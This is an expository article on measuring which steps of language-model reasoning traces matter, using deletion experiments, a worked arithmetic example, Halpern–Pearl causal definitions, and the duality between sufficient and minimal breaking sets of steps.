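# Individually dispensable but jointly necessary steps in long reasoning traces

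## Reasoning traces, step deletion and the pattern to be explained

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and stating its final answer. Traces began with chain-of-thought prompting, in which users asked a model to write out its working and got better answers than when they asked for the answer alone. Developers later trained models to do this by default. These reasoning models write hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of trace per turn, and according to *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), a long conversation now contains more trace than answer.

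Every token takes time and money to generate, so engineers want to know which parts of a trace they can cut. Safety researchers read the trace, which is in ordinary language, to learn how a model reached its answer and to catch misbehaviour. This makes sense only if the text affected the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, warn that inspecting a step with no effect on the prediction may give a misleading view of the model's computation.

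One way to test whether a step in a reasoning trace contributed to the answer is to delete it and check whether the answer changes. In long traces, researchers can usually delete any one step without changing the answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that more than 90% of steps were individually dispensable. Yet deleting several of those same steps at once can change the answer.

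### Steps and deletion tests

A step is a stretch of the trace that an experimenter treats as one unit. The model's output does not determine where one step ends and the next begins, so each research team picks a rule. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use sentences, arguing that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning moves. Their twenty traces, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on hard mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Zhai and colleagues use coarser steps. They split at blank lines and before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", then merge every piece shorter than twelve words into the piece before it.

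The splitting rule determines how much text a single deletion removes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zhai and colleagues count 32 steps in the average correct trace of a small DeepSeek model. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, split at every sentence end as well as at blank lines, and count 87 for the same model on the same benchmark. The two teams did not study identical traces, but most of the gap probably comes from the splitting rule. Finer splitting also makes a step more likely to look dispensable, because the next sentence often repeats part of what the last one established. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) checks whether a blank line is a reasonable step boundary, and its deletion experiments remove whole segments at once, such as 10% or 20% of the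 trace.

After the trace is split into steps, the experimenter can test each one by single-step deletion, also called leave-one-out, which removes one step and keeps the rest word for word. The model then receives the question, the shortened trace, the marker that normally closes its thinking, and the opening of an answer sentence such as "The final answer is", so it has little to do except fill in the answer. The experimenter compares this answer with the one the model gives when the trace is whole. A step is critical if deleting it alone changes the answer.

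The teams' methods differ, and some of the differences affect what the results mean. Zhai and colleagues insert a note about the missing step and generate one completion of at most 64 tokens, without randomness. Nikankin and colleagues generate five completions with some randomness and accept a shortened trace if at least four are correct. Both teams compare the model's answers with the correct solution. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces short instead of removing steps from the middle, and compare the resulting answers with the model's answer after its full trace, whether or not that answer was correct. Their standard is better for studying what causes a model's answer because it also applies when the answer is wrong.

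Forcing an immediate answer also stops the model from repairing the gap, which it might well do if it could keep writing. Bogdan and colleagues instead have the model rewrite everything after the chosen point, a hundred times per sentence. This tests something different from deleting a step while keeping the rest of the text frozen, which is what the example below does.

### A worked example

Take the question 17×24 + 13×37, and suppose a model writes a trace of three steps before answering 889.

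- **A.** 17×24 = 408.
- **B.** Checking 17×24 another way: 25×17 − 17 = 408.
- **C.** 13×37 = 481.

Checks like B are common in real traces. Nikankin and colleagues give an example in which a DeepSeek model calculates how many weeks it takes to earn $400 at $16 a week. The model divides to get 25, then writes that it is double-checking and reaches 25 again by adding ten weeks' pay ($160) to fifteen weeks' pay ($240).

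Real models' responses to deleted steps are hard to predict, so this example uses a simple hypothetical reader instead. The reader can add products stated in the trace but cannot multiply. It answers 889 if the remaining steps contain both 408 and 481, and otherwise it fails. A trace with three steps has 2³ = 8 possible subsets to keep.

| Steps kept | Steps deleted | Products still stated | Answer 889? |
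|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | 408 and 481 | yes |
| B, C | A | 408 and 481 | yes |
| A, C | B | 408 and 481 | yes |
| A, B | C | 408 | no |
| C | A, B | 481 | no |
| B | A, C | 408 | no |
| A | B, C | 408 | no |
| none | A, B, C | neither | no |

The answer survives exactly when C remains and at least one of A and B remains. Single-step deletion covers only three of the eight rows, the ones with a single letter in the second column. In those rows, deleting C loses the answer, while deleting A or B alone does not. Deleting A and B together also loses the answer, which shows that they mattered, but an experimenter who removes one step at a time never tests that case.

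A set of steps is sufficient if keeping only those steps preserves the answer. The "yes" rows give three sufficient sets: {A, B, C}, {A, C} and {B, C}. The last two are minimal, because neither yields 889 if any step is removed.

The same table read by its second column gives the breaking sets. A breaking set is a set of steps whose joint deletion changes the answer, so there is one for each failing row: {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. A breaking set is minimal if no proper subset of it also breaks the answer, which leaves {C} and {A, B}. A minimal breaking set with two or more members is a redundancy set. Here that is {A, B}: either step can go alone, but not both. (The pair {A, C} turns up both as a sufficient set and as a breaking set. There is no contradiction in that, because sufficiency concerns what stays and breaking concerns what goes.)

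Here, calling A and B "jointly necessary" for the answer means that at least one of them must stay. The answer requires "A or B", and a disjunction can be necessary even when neither of its halves is. The phrase can also mean that every one of the steps must stay, as with A and C in a shorter trace that never contained B. In that sense each step would be critical, so single-step deletion would find them all and there would be nothing to explain.

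### Two explanations of a null result

When a deletion leaves the answer unchanged, experimenters call the result null. A reader that can multiply answers 889 in all eight rows. Deleting A therefore produces a null result both for this reader and for the one that cannot multiply, but for different reasons. The reader that cannot multiply can still get the same product from B, while the other does not need the trace.

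In this example, deleting step C reveals the difference between the readers because only the weaker one fails without it. This works only because no other step backs up C. If we add a check on C, such as 13×40 − 39 = 481, both readers return 889 after any single-step deletion. Null results for every single-step deletion are therefore equally consistent with a trace whose steps can substitute for one another and a trace that was never needed.

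The remedy is to also measure the no-trace baseline, which is how often the model gives the answer when the experimenter removes the whole trace. This baseline is 0% for the reader that cannot multiply and 100% for the one that can.

For a reader that always responds the same way to the same text, a failing baseline and null results for every single-step deletion guarantee that the trace contains a redundancy set, whose steps compensate for one another's deletion. The baseline fails when deleting every step changes the answer, which makes the full set of steps a breaking set. The smallest breaking set within it has at least two members, because no single step is critical, and it is minimal, because no smaller set breaks the answer. It is therefore a redundancy set.

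However, the baseline does not show which steps are needed. If a filler sentence such as "Let me think" were added to the example, deleting it would give the same null result as deleting A, even though A can supply a product and the filler can supply nothing.

To screen out problems that don't need a reasoning trace, Nikankin and colleagues put each question to the model five times with no reasoning and keep it only if the model fails at least four times. By their counts, this removed between 17% and 28% of finished traces on MATH-500, depending on the model, and between 8% and 16% on HARP, a larger collection of mathematics problems. Had those traces been kept, finding that deleting a step had no effect could have been mistaken for evidence that the step was redundant. The cut-off is a compromise, since a problem that the model solves without reasoning in one of five attempts still counts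 as needing its trace. Scalena and colleagues drop a trace if the model is already right without it, or if the full trace raises the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

The main measure used by Zhai and colleagues is the smallest number of opening steps after which a model, forced to answer, is correct. In six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median was one step. In one 86-step trace, on the domain of log x², the first step was enough. These results are hard to interpret because the count starts at one, so the measure doesn't include a baseline with no steps. The first step may have supplied what the model needed, or the model may have been able to answer from the question alone.

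The same doubt applies to an example in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), in which a DeepSeek model had to find the fastest of several students. After the first step, the probability of its eventual answer was already 0.97. The model then took ten more steps to compute average speeds for five runners. The arithmetic was all correct, but none of these steps changed the probability by more than 0.03, so they look unnecessary for reaching the answer. Only a measurement taken before the first step could show whether that step was necessary.

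The baseline measures what a model can do without the trace. Even if the baseline is high, the model may still use the trace when it has one. For example, a model that can multiply might still copy 408 from step A instead of calculating it, using the trace without needing it.

### From "removable" to "played no part"

Some researchers infer from a null result that reasoning steps have no causal influence. Scalena and colleagues find that a model's forced answer often settles at a single point, well before the trace ends, and that cutting off the later steps leaves the answer's probability essentially unchanged. They call those steps "epiphenomenal", a term from the philosophy of mind for something that accompanies a process without influencing it.

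The worked example makes that inference look doubtful. If the trace runs A, C, B and is cut after C, the reader already has 889, so B is labelled epiphenomenal. If it runs B, C, A and is cut after C, A gets the label instead. All eight rows of the table are the same under either order. The order only changes which of two interchangeable steps comes last, and coming last is weak evidence that a step had no influence on a reader that sees the whole trace.

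Scalena and colleagues also ran a second test, using an open OpenAI model and problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. They kept the full trace but altered some of the numbers in the supposedly idle tail after the settling point. The model kept its original answer in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of those numbers, and in 72% when they altered half. This shows that the model's answer is sensitive to what the tail contains. The original tail may still have contributed nothing, because incorrect numbers can mislead a model even if it did not need the original ones.

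Zhao and colleagues also call steps with little measured effect "decorative", but their criterion is stricter. They test each step once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered, because a step can matter causally even when the surrounding text makes it unnecessary. Step B, for example, adds no new information when A is intact, but is the only place where the right product appears when A is corrupted.

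The general question is whether a step that is removable must have played no causal part. In the example, A and B are each removable, so this inference implies that neither played a part. But the reader cannot multiply, so it must have gotten 408 from at least one of them.

It is harder to tell exactly which steps the reader used, because the table would be the same whether it used both A and B or took the number from A and never used B. Theorists of causation call the first case overdetermination and the second preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) discusses both, with preemption meaning that two routes could each have produced an outcome but only one operated. It also describes a family of accounts in which a cause is a necessary element of some set that is sufficient for the outcome. A is a cause in this sense because it is a necessary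 element of {A, C}.

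## When a dispensable step is still a cause: the Halpern–Pearl definitions

Anyone who infers from a null result that a step played no part is relying on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which one event caused another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Hume stated a version of it in 1748. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Single-step deletion applies this test to traces, and a critical step is a but-for cause of the answer.

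The but-for test fails when two events would each have been enough to cause the outcome. In the standard example, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and either one alone would have burned the forest down. There would still have been a fire without the match or without the lightning, so under this test neither caused it. Steps A and B in the worked example are redundant in the same way. Both supply 408, so the reader that cannot multiply still has that number if only one of them is removed.

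The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed repairing the but-for test by applying it under a contingency, a hypothetical change to something else. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause. Deciding which contingencies to allow is difficult, and the rule has changed twice. The 2001 conference paper *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013) gave the original definition, and the 2005 journal version (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) updated it. The, citation years for these two versions are those of the online copies. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) then replaced the updated rule with a simpler one.

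### Structural equations

All three definitions apply to a structural model of the situation, which consists of variables and equations. The exogenous variables describe background conditions that the modeller takes for granted, such as whether the wood is dry, and their values make up the context, u. The other variables are endogenous, and each has an equation that determines its value.

In the forest fire example, let L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and FF = 1 if the forest burns. In the disjunctive version, either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, so FF = max(L, MD). In the conjunctive version, the wood is so wet that it takes both, so FF = min(L, MD).

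These equations work like assignments in a computer program: the right side determines the left, not the other way round. To test what would have happened if a variable had been different, the modeller replaces its equation with a chosen value. An arrow in square brackets denotes this replacement. In the disjunctive version, [MD ← 0](FF = 1) is true because there is still a fire if someone stops the arsonist. The formula [L ← 0, MD ← 0](FF = 0) is also true. The prefix (M, u) ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in model M and context u.

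### The three definitions

A candidate cause is a set of variables X with their actual values x. The effect is a statement φ, such as FF = 1. Two of the three conditions are the same in every version:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the candidate cause and the effect actually happened.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

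The versions differ in AC2. For the original definition, the modeller splits the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X inside Z. Roughly, Z holds the process that leads from cause to effect and W holds everything off to the side. There must then be some hypothetical values x′ for X and w′ for W that satisfy both of these clauses:

- **AC2(a).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. Under the contingency W = w′, changing X removes the effect.
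- **AC2(b).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values. Under the same contingency, the effect survives if X keeps its actual value, even after the modeller returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

AC2(a) is the but-for test with a contingency added. The contingency is meant to reveal the influence of X, so AC2(b) requires that the effect still occur under the contingency when X keeps its actual value.

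The updated definition keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the other clause:

- **AC2(bᵘ).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. The effect must now also survive if the modeller carries out only part of the contingency.

The modified definition has one clause in place of two:

- **AC2(aᵐ).** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w\*, and a setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ.

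Here a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. Lightning did strike, so a contingency without lightning is not allowed. No second clause is necessary, because the effect still occurs when X and W keep their actual values.

In the conjunctive fire, the lightning and the match are separate causes under all three definitions, because each is a but-for cause. In the disjunctive fire, each is still a cause by itself under the original and updated definitions, because the fire depends on it in the contingency where the other is absent. Under the modified definition, neither is a cause by itself. Preventing the fire requires changing both L and MD, so the cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1, and Halpern calls each conjunct "part of a cause".

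### The verdicts on A, B and C

The simplest model of a deletion test is flat, meaning that every step is a direct input to the answer and no step depends on another. This suits frozen text, where deleting one step doesn't change the wording of the others. Let A, B and C each equal 1 if its step is in the text and 0 if the experimenter has deleted it, and let Y = 1 if the reader answers 889. For the reader that cannot multiply, the equation is Y = min(C, max(A, B)). In the actual trace, all four variables equal 1.

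To test A under the updated definition, we put B in W and set it to 0. With B deleted, the reader no longer answers 889 if A is deleted too, so AC2(a) holds. With A in place, the reader answers 889 whether or not B is present, so AC2(bᵘ) also holds and A is a cause. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that B is a cause.

Under the modified definition, B has to stay in the text because it was actually there, and deleting A then does not change the answer. Deleting both steps loses the answer, but deleting either one alone does not, so the cause is the conjunction A = 1 ∧ B = 1.

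| Candidate | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| A | cause, if B is absent in the contingency | part of a cause |
| B | cause, if A is absent in the contingency | part of a cause |
| C | cause | cause |
| A and B together | not a cause (not minimal) | cause |
| A and C together | not a cause (not minimal) | not a cause (not minimal) |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and separately Hopkins, proved that a cause under the original definition is always a single variable, which explains the entry for A and B together. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that the updated definition allows causes with more than one variable, although it gives the same verdicts as the original in this example.

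The modified definition preserves more information than the updated one. In a shorter trace that never contained B, A and C are each critical. Under the updated definition, both are causes in either trace, so an engineer could not tell from the list of causes that A is safe to cut from the longer trace but not from the shorter one. Under the modified definition, the causes are {A} and {C} in the shorter trace, and {A, B} and {C} in the longer one.

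The reader that can multiply answers 889 from any subset of the steps, so Y never changes, AC2(a) fails under every contingency, and no step is a cause or part of one. The definitions thus separate the two explanations of a null result, because steps that have substitutes are causes or parts of causes, while steps in a trace that was never needed are neither. However, the flat model has no variable for whether the reader that can multiply copied 408 from A anyway. The modeller would have to add one, as in cases of preemption.

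### Causes as minimal breaking sets

In any flat model of deletion, the sets of steps that are causes under the modified definition are exactly the minimal breaking sets. This is why the definition and the breaking sets agree on {C} and {A, B} in the worked example.

In a trace where every step is present and the model gives its usual answer, AC1 holds for any set of steps X. AC2(aᵐ) allows the experimenter to delete steps in X while freezing others in place. But in a flat model the other steps would have stayed in place anyway, so freezing them makes no difference. (Freezing the answer would only prevent it from changing.) AC2(aᵐ) therefore holds for X exactly when deleting some or all of X changes the answer, that is, when X contains a breaking set. AC3 adds that no proper subset of X contains one, so AC2(aᵐ) and AC3 both hold exactly when X is a minimal breaking set.

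A critical step is therefore a cause with one member, and a redundancy set is a cause with several. Deleting one step at a time identifies every critical step but no redundancy sets. If more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable, as Zhai and colleagues found, then in a flat model fewer than 10% are causes on their own.

The definitions are closer than the table makes them look, because Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. For flat models the proof is short. Suppose A belongs to a minimal breaking set, and let the contingency be that all the set's other members are deleted. If A stays in the text, the answer survives the deletion of some or all of those members, because a minimal breaking set contains no smaller breaking set. If A is deleted too, the whole set is gone and the answer fails. Both clauses of the updated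 definition therefore hold, so A is a cause. The general proof takes more work because variables between cause and effect may also change.

The converse is false in general, but it holds for flat models in which restoring a step never loses the answer. If, with some other steps deleted, the answer survives when A is kept and fails when A is deleted too, then those other steps plus A form a breaking set, which contains a minimal breaking set. That minimal set must include A, because otherwise deleting the other steps alone would have lost the answer. For such traces, the updated and modified definitions pick out the same steps and differ only in whether each step counts as a cause or as part of a cause.

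### Individual causes or a collective one?

Philosophers had been arguing about this choice of words for decades. Suppose two vandals throw rocks that shatter a window at the same moment. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) calls the view that each throw is a cause individualism, and the view that only the two throws together are a cause collectivism. The updated definition agrees with individualism that steps A and B are each a cause. The modified definition is closer to collectivism, though it still counts each step as "part of a cause".

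Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, defined causation through chains of but-for dependence and left symmetric cases aside because he had no firm intuitions about them. According to Schaffer, Lewis later took the collectivist view for theoretical reasons, as did J. L. Mackie. A plain but-for test leads directly to that view, because the window would still have broken if one throw had been removed, but not if both had been.

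People use the concept of a cause to predict effects, explain them, bring them about and assign blame. Schaffer defends individualism mainly by arguing that a single overdetermining throw serves all four purposes. For example, someone who learns only that the first rock is flying at the window can predict that the window will break. Much of this carries over to reasoning steps, though blame has no obvious counterpart for sentences. Given C, the presence of A is enough to predict that the reader will answer 889, and "the text gave 408 in step A" is a decent explanation of how the reader could.

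One of Schaffer's cases, taken from Louis Loeb, is about reasoning. A man works out that the dog must be outside at the very moment he sees it through the window. Seeing the dog would have been enough to convince him, but he also inferred that it was outside, and inferring a conclusion from a premise seems to require that believing the premise caused him to believe the conclusion. So his belief in the premise was a cause, even though it was dispensable. Loeb thought that remembering and inferring require individual causes but that killing and coercion require collective ones, since it is unclear whether either of two simultaneous assassins individually killed the victim. Schaffer replies that an unclear verdict is not evidence for either side.

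D. H. Mellor argued for collectivism from probability. He held that prediction and explanation require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, and one rock cannot do this if the other has already made the effect certain. By the same reasoning, a step is not a cause if deleting it alone has no effect. Schaffer replies with the example of a feeble vandal whose throw stops a much stronger one from throwing. The feeble throw lowers the chance that the window breaks, yet if it does break the window, it is plainly the cause. This seems to me the weak point of any purely probabilistic test, including experiments that score a step by how much deleting it changes the answer's probability.

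Another way out is to deny that overdetermination ever happens. Martin Bunzl pointed out that each rock makes some difference to exactly how the window shatters, so each is necessary for that precise shattering. Similarly, if an experimenter defines the effect as "the model gives 889 with probability 0.973" rather than just "the model gives 889", nearly every step in the trace becomes critical. Schaffer, citing Lewis, objects that this counts too many things as causes. A hound baying in the distance would be among the causes of a murder. Experimenters therefore need to decide how large a change in the answer counts before they delete any steps.

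Schaffer argues that overdetermination is everywhere. When one big rock hits a window, its eastern and western halves arrive at once, and either half might have been enough to break it. He is answering Jaegwon Kim, who objected that overdetermination is too rare to matter because two rocks would arrive at once only through conspiracy or coincidence. Reasoning traces look more like the big rock than like the two vandals' rocks, since models routinely double-check and restate their results.

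Some positions fall outside the two camps. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that for some pairs of events there is no fact about whether one caused the other, and applies this idea to symmetric overdetermination. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation for a theory to capture.

This dispute matters less for deletion experiments than one might expect, because individualists and collectivists agree that the two throws played a part in breaking the window and that removing both would have saved it. Neither camp can conclude that A and B played no part just because each is removable on its own.

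### Are the contingencies too permissive?

A more serious worry is that contingencies make causes too easy to find. If an experimenter may delete any number of other steps, almost any step might matter under some deletion. The original and updated definitions need only one contingency that works, and in a trace of 32 steps, the average that Zhai and colleagues counted on MATH-500, each step has 2³¹ possible contingencies, more than two billion.

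The worry doesn't apply to the simple reader. Deleting a filler sentence doesn't change its answer under any contingency, so filler is not a cause under any of the definitions. But when most of a trace is deleted, a real model's answer may depend on some sentence more or less by accident.

The original definition does let in false causes even without accidents. Hopkins and Pearl showed this with a story about a prisoner, which Halpern and Pearl retell. The prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man shoots it, or if a third man loads and shoots his own. In the story, the first man loads the gun, the second does not shoot, and the third kills the prisoner. Loading the unused gun should not count as a cause of death. But under the contingency in which the second man shoots and the third does not, the prisoner dies only if the first man loaded the gun. AC2(a) and AC2(b) therefore both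 hold, and the original definition makes the loading a cause.

At first sight this could not happen with deletions, since the contingency adds a shot that no one fired and deleting steps adds nothing. It can, however, when a trace contains a mistake and its correction:

- **A.** 17×24 = 408.
- **M.** Wait, that should be 418.
- **R.** No, 25×17 − 17 = 408, so 418 was wrong.
- **C.** 13×37 = 481.

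Suppose the reader uses the last value when the text gives conflicting values for a product. The reader then has 408 if R is present, or if A is present and M is absent. This has the same structure as the prisoner example, with A as the loaded gun, the deletion of M as the shot that was never fired, and R as the third man. A makes a difference only if both M and R are removed. Under the original definition, that contingency is allowed, so A is a cause.

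AC2(bᵘ) rules out A as a cause. It requires the answer to stay the same under every part of the contingency while A is in place, but deleting R alone changes the answer, because the reader then uses 418 and answers 899. Under the modified definition, A is not even part of a cause, because the minimal breaking sets are {R} and {C}. I still would not call the original verdict absurd, because an engineer who cuts both M and R has to keep A.

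The stricter clause also gives some protection against a step qualifying as a cause through one lucky combination of deletions. Suppose a step matters only after thirty others are deleted. Under the updated definition, it qualifies only if the answer survives with the step in place when any of the roughly one billion subsets of those thirty is deleted.

Even so, the updated definition can give strange results when variables have more than two values. Halpern gives an example from Jonathan Livengood, in which one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. Adding a third candidate who receives no votes makes them causes, because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one more switch from a losing voter would have produced a tie. Under the modified definition, the losing voters are not causes.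 Eight switches from the winner to the runner-up would already have changed the result, so minimality excludes everyone else.

Halpern's example of two polluters makes the same point with quantities. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, the case has the same structure as the disjunctive fire, since either company's dumping alone would have killed them. If it takes 80, company A is the only cause under the modified definition. Under the updated definition, company B's status depends on whether company A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms instead. For a trace, the corresponding choice is whether an experimenter may only delete steps or may also shorten them and change their numbers. Allowing more kinds of edits can make a step count as a cause even though the text the model actually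 read is the same.

The modified definition avoids these results by banning contingencies that did not happen. But it is still permissive about parts of causes, because a step counts as one if deleting it together with enough others changes the answer. If a trace states a result twenty times, each statement is part of a cause with twenty members. This is correct, but we learn little from it about how much any one statement matters, which is what a degree of responsibility is meant to measure.

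### What is normal for a pruned trace?

Some doubtful results remain under every version of AC2. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock take from earlier work, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the man drinks the coffee and lives. Most people deny that the antidote caused him to survive. But he survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard acts, and this equation has the same form as the one for the disjunctive fire. A definition that uses only the equations therefore can't count the match as a cause of the fire without also counting the antidote as a cause of the man's survival. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision.

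Their solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are. The notation s ⪰ s′ means that situation s is at least as normal as s′, and some pairs may have no ranking. When AC2(a) holds, the witness is the situation that results from changing X and imposing the contingency. Halpern and Hitchcock also require the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened. For the antidote, the witness is a cup with poison and no antidote. Poison in coffee is less normal than no poison, but a missing antidote is more normal than an antidote. The witness and the actual situation are therefore incomparable, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

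An idle check such as B resembles the antidote in that it guards against an error in A, and A contains no error. Whether the ranking should exclude it depends on what "normal" means, which Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open. They mention what is statistically common, what moral or legal rules prescribe, how a machine is supposed to work, and the state in which a system started. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) points out that a single ranking has to cover both statistical and normative kinds of normality. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, kept the two kinds separate when they combined the modified definition with norms to reproduce human judgements about short stories. They classed the proper functioning of machines as a prescriptive norm.

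None of these papers ranks pruned traces by normality, and the obvious choices of norm have problems. If the norm is the starting state, which for a trace is a blank page, every deletion makes the text more normal, so every contingency passes and the requirement excludes nothing. If the norm is the full trace the model wrote, every deletion makes the text less normal, so no witness passes and even C, which the reader needs, stops being a cause.

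A statistical norm looks more promising, but it wouldn't separate A from B. An experimenter could sample many traces for the same question and treat a pruned trace as normal if the model often writes something like it. Many traces have no check, so one with A and C but without B would rank high. But the witness for both A and B is the text with both steps gone, so they pass or fail together, as the lightning and the match do. The requirement would also throw out most causes on easy problems, including critical steps, because a witness is a text from which the model fails, and a model that nearly always solves a problem will seldom write one.

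The graded form of the proposal fits traces better. Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to compare causes, so that a cause is stronger if its most normal witness is more normal, and no witness has to meet a fixed threshold. Suppose one step matters after a single neighbouring check is deleted, in a text that still reads as an argument, and another matters only when three disconnected sentences remain. The first step is the stronger cause. Grading addresses the worry that the definition is too permissive by ranking causes with less normal witnesses lower instead of excluding them. It also fits the suspicion that a model's response to a heavily cut text reveals little about how it processed the full one.

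Halpern and Pearl have an older and cruder method for the same purpose. They let the modeller exclude certain settings, for instance so that Vladimir Putin's failure to water a stranger's plant doesn't count as a cause of its death. An experimenter could likewise exclude deletions that leave a sentence referring to something no longer in the text.

Either way, someone has to choose, and Halpern and Hitchcock accept this. In their account, once the variables are settled, the equations are objective and interventions can test them, while the ranking is a judgement that people can defend or criticise with reasons. For a trace, the equation is the table of which subsets preserve the answer. Two experimenters can agree on every row of that table and still disagree about whether B was a cause, if one regards the text without A and B as a fair test and the other does not.

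## Sufficient sets, redundancy sets and how to find them

The table of which subsets of steps preserve the answer contains everything a deletion experiment can reveal about a trace, but its length doubles with each added step. For a trace of 20 steps, the table has 1,048,576 rows. If we assume monotonicity, meaning that adding steps never destroys the answer, then every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. A list of sets, often a short one, can then replace the table. The worked example is monotone because a reader that has 408 and 481 still has them when it gets more text.

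In a monotone trace, the answer survives exactly when the kept steps include at least one minimal sufficient set, so {A, C} and {B, C} determine all eight rows of the earlier table. The minimal sufficient sets also determine the breaking sets.

### The duality between sufficient and breaking sets

Let N be the full set of steps. Deleting a set D leaves N∖D, so D is a breaking set exactly when N∖D is not sufficient. We want to prove that D is a breaking set exactly when it shares at least one step with every sufficient set.

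- Suppose D shares a step with every sufficient set. N∖D shares no step with D, so it cannot be one of the sufficient sets. Keeping only N∖D therefore loses the answer, and D is a breaking set.
- Suppose instead that some sufficient set S has no step in D. Then S lies inside N∖D. By monotonicity N∖D is sufficient as well, so deleting D does no harm.

A set that shares a step with every set in a list is a hitting set of that list. Every sufficient set contains a minimal one, so a set that hits all the minimal ones hits every sufficient set. The minimal breaking sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. To hit both {A, C} and {B, C}, we can take C, which is in both, or take A from one and B from the other. This gives {C} and {A, B}, the same two sets as before.

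The minimal sufficient sets are also the minimal hitting sets of the minimal breaking sets. A sufficient set hits every breaking set, by the proof above. If S is not sufficient, then N∖S is a breaking set that S does not hit. Anyone with a complete list of either kind of minimal set can therefore compute the other without running the model again.

If the model needs no trace, the empty set is sufficient. No set can share a step with the empty set, so there are no breaking sets.

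The same theorem appears in work on explaining classifiers, with input features in place of steps. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states it for two kinds of explanation, minimal sets of features that fix a prediction and minimal sets of features that can change it if they are free to vary. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives it from an older result about contradictory logical formulas.

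Safety engineers use the duality too. A fault tree is a diagram of AND and OR gates that shows how component failures combine into a system failure. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a canal lock in Utrecht, where people watching an underwater camera ring an online doorbell when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator miss the fish. If we read "this component failed" as "this step is present" and "the lock stays shut" as "the model gives its answer", the engineers' minimal cut sets are minimal sufficient sets and their minimal path sets are minimal breaking sets. The paper proves that, among component failures that actually happened, the causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition are exactly the minimal path sets. This extends the match between causes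 and minimal breaking sets from flat models to monotone models with intermediate layers of gates.

### Critical, substitutable and irrelevant steps

Deleting a critical step is enough to break the answer, so by the duality that step belongs to every sufficient set. A trace with two disjoint sufficient sets therefore has no critical step. For example, if a model solves a problem twice by separate routes, deleting any single step leaves the answer intact. With k disjoint sufficient sets, every breaking set must contain a step from each, so any k − 1 steps can be deleted without losing the answer.

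The converse is false. Suppose a trace states three consistent equations in two unknowns, any two of which determine the solution, and the reader can solve them. The minimal sufficient sets are the three pairs of equations. No equation is critical, because the other two suffice, but any two pairs share an equation, so the trace does not contain two separate derivations.

A step lies in some minimal breaking set exactly when it lies in some minimal sufficient set. Suppose step s lies in a minimal sufficient set S. Without s, the rest of S is not sufficient, so deleting s together with everything outside S breaks the answer. This deleted set contains a minimal breaking set, which must include a step of S. The only step of S in the larger set is s, so the minimal breaking set contains s. The proof of the other direction is the same with "sufficient" and "breaking" exchanged.

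Each step of a monotone trace therefore falls into one of three classes:

| Class | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal breaking sets | Deleting the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | in all of them | forms one by itself | changes the answer |
| Substitutable | in some but not all | in at least one redundancy set | no change |
| Irrelevant | in none | in none | no change |

In the worked example, C is critical, A and B are substitutable, and a filler sentence such as "Let me think" would be irrelevant. The last column shows that single-step deletion identifies critical steps but cannot distinguish substitutable steps from irrelevant ones. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) warn in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* that duplicate steps may each score low when deleted alone, even though the group supports the answer.

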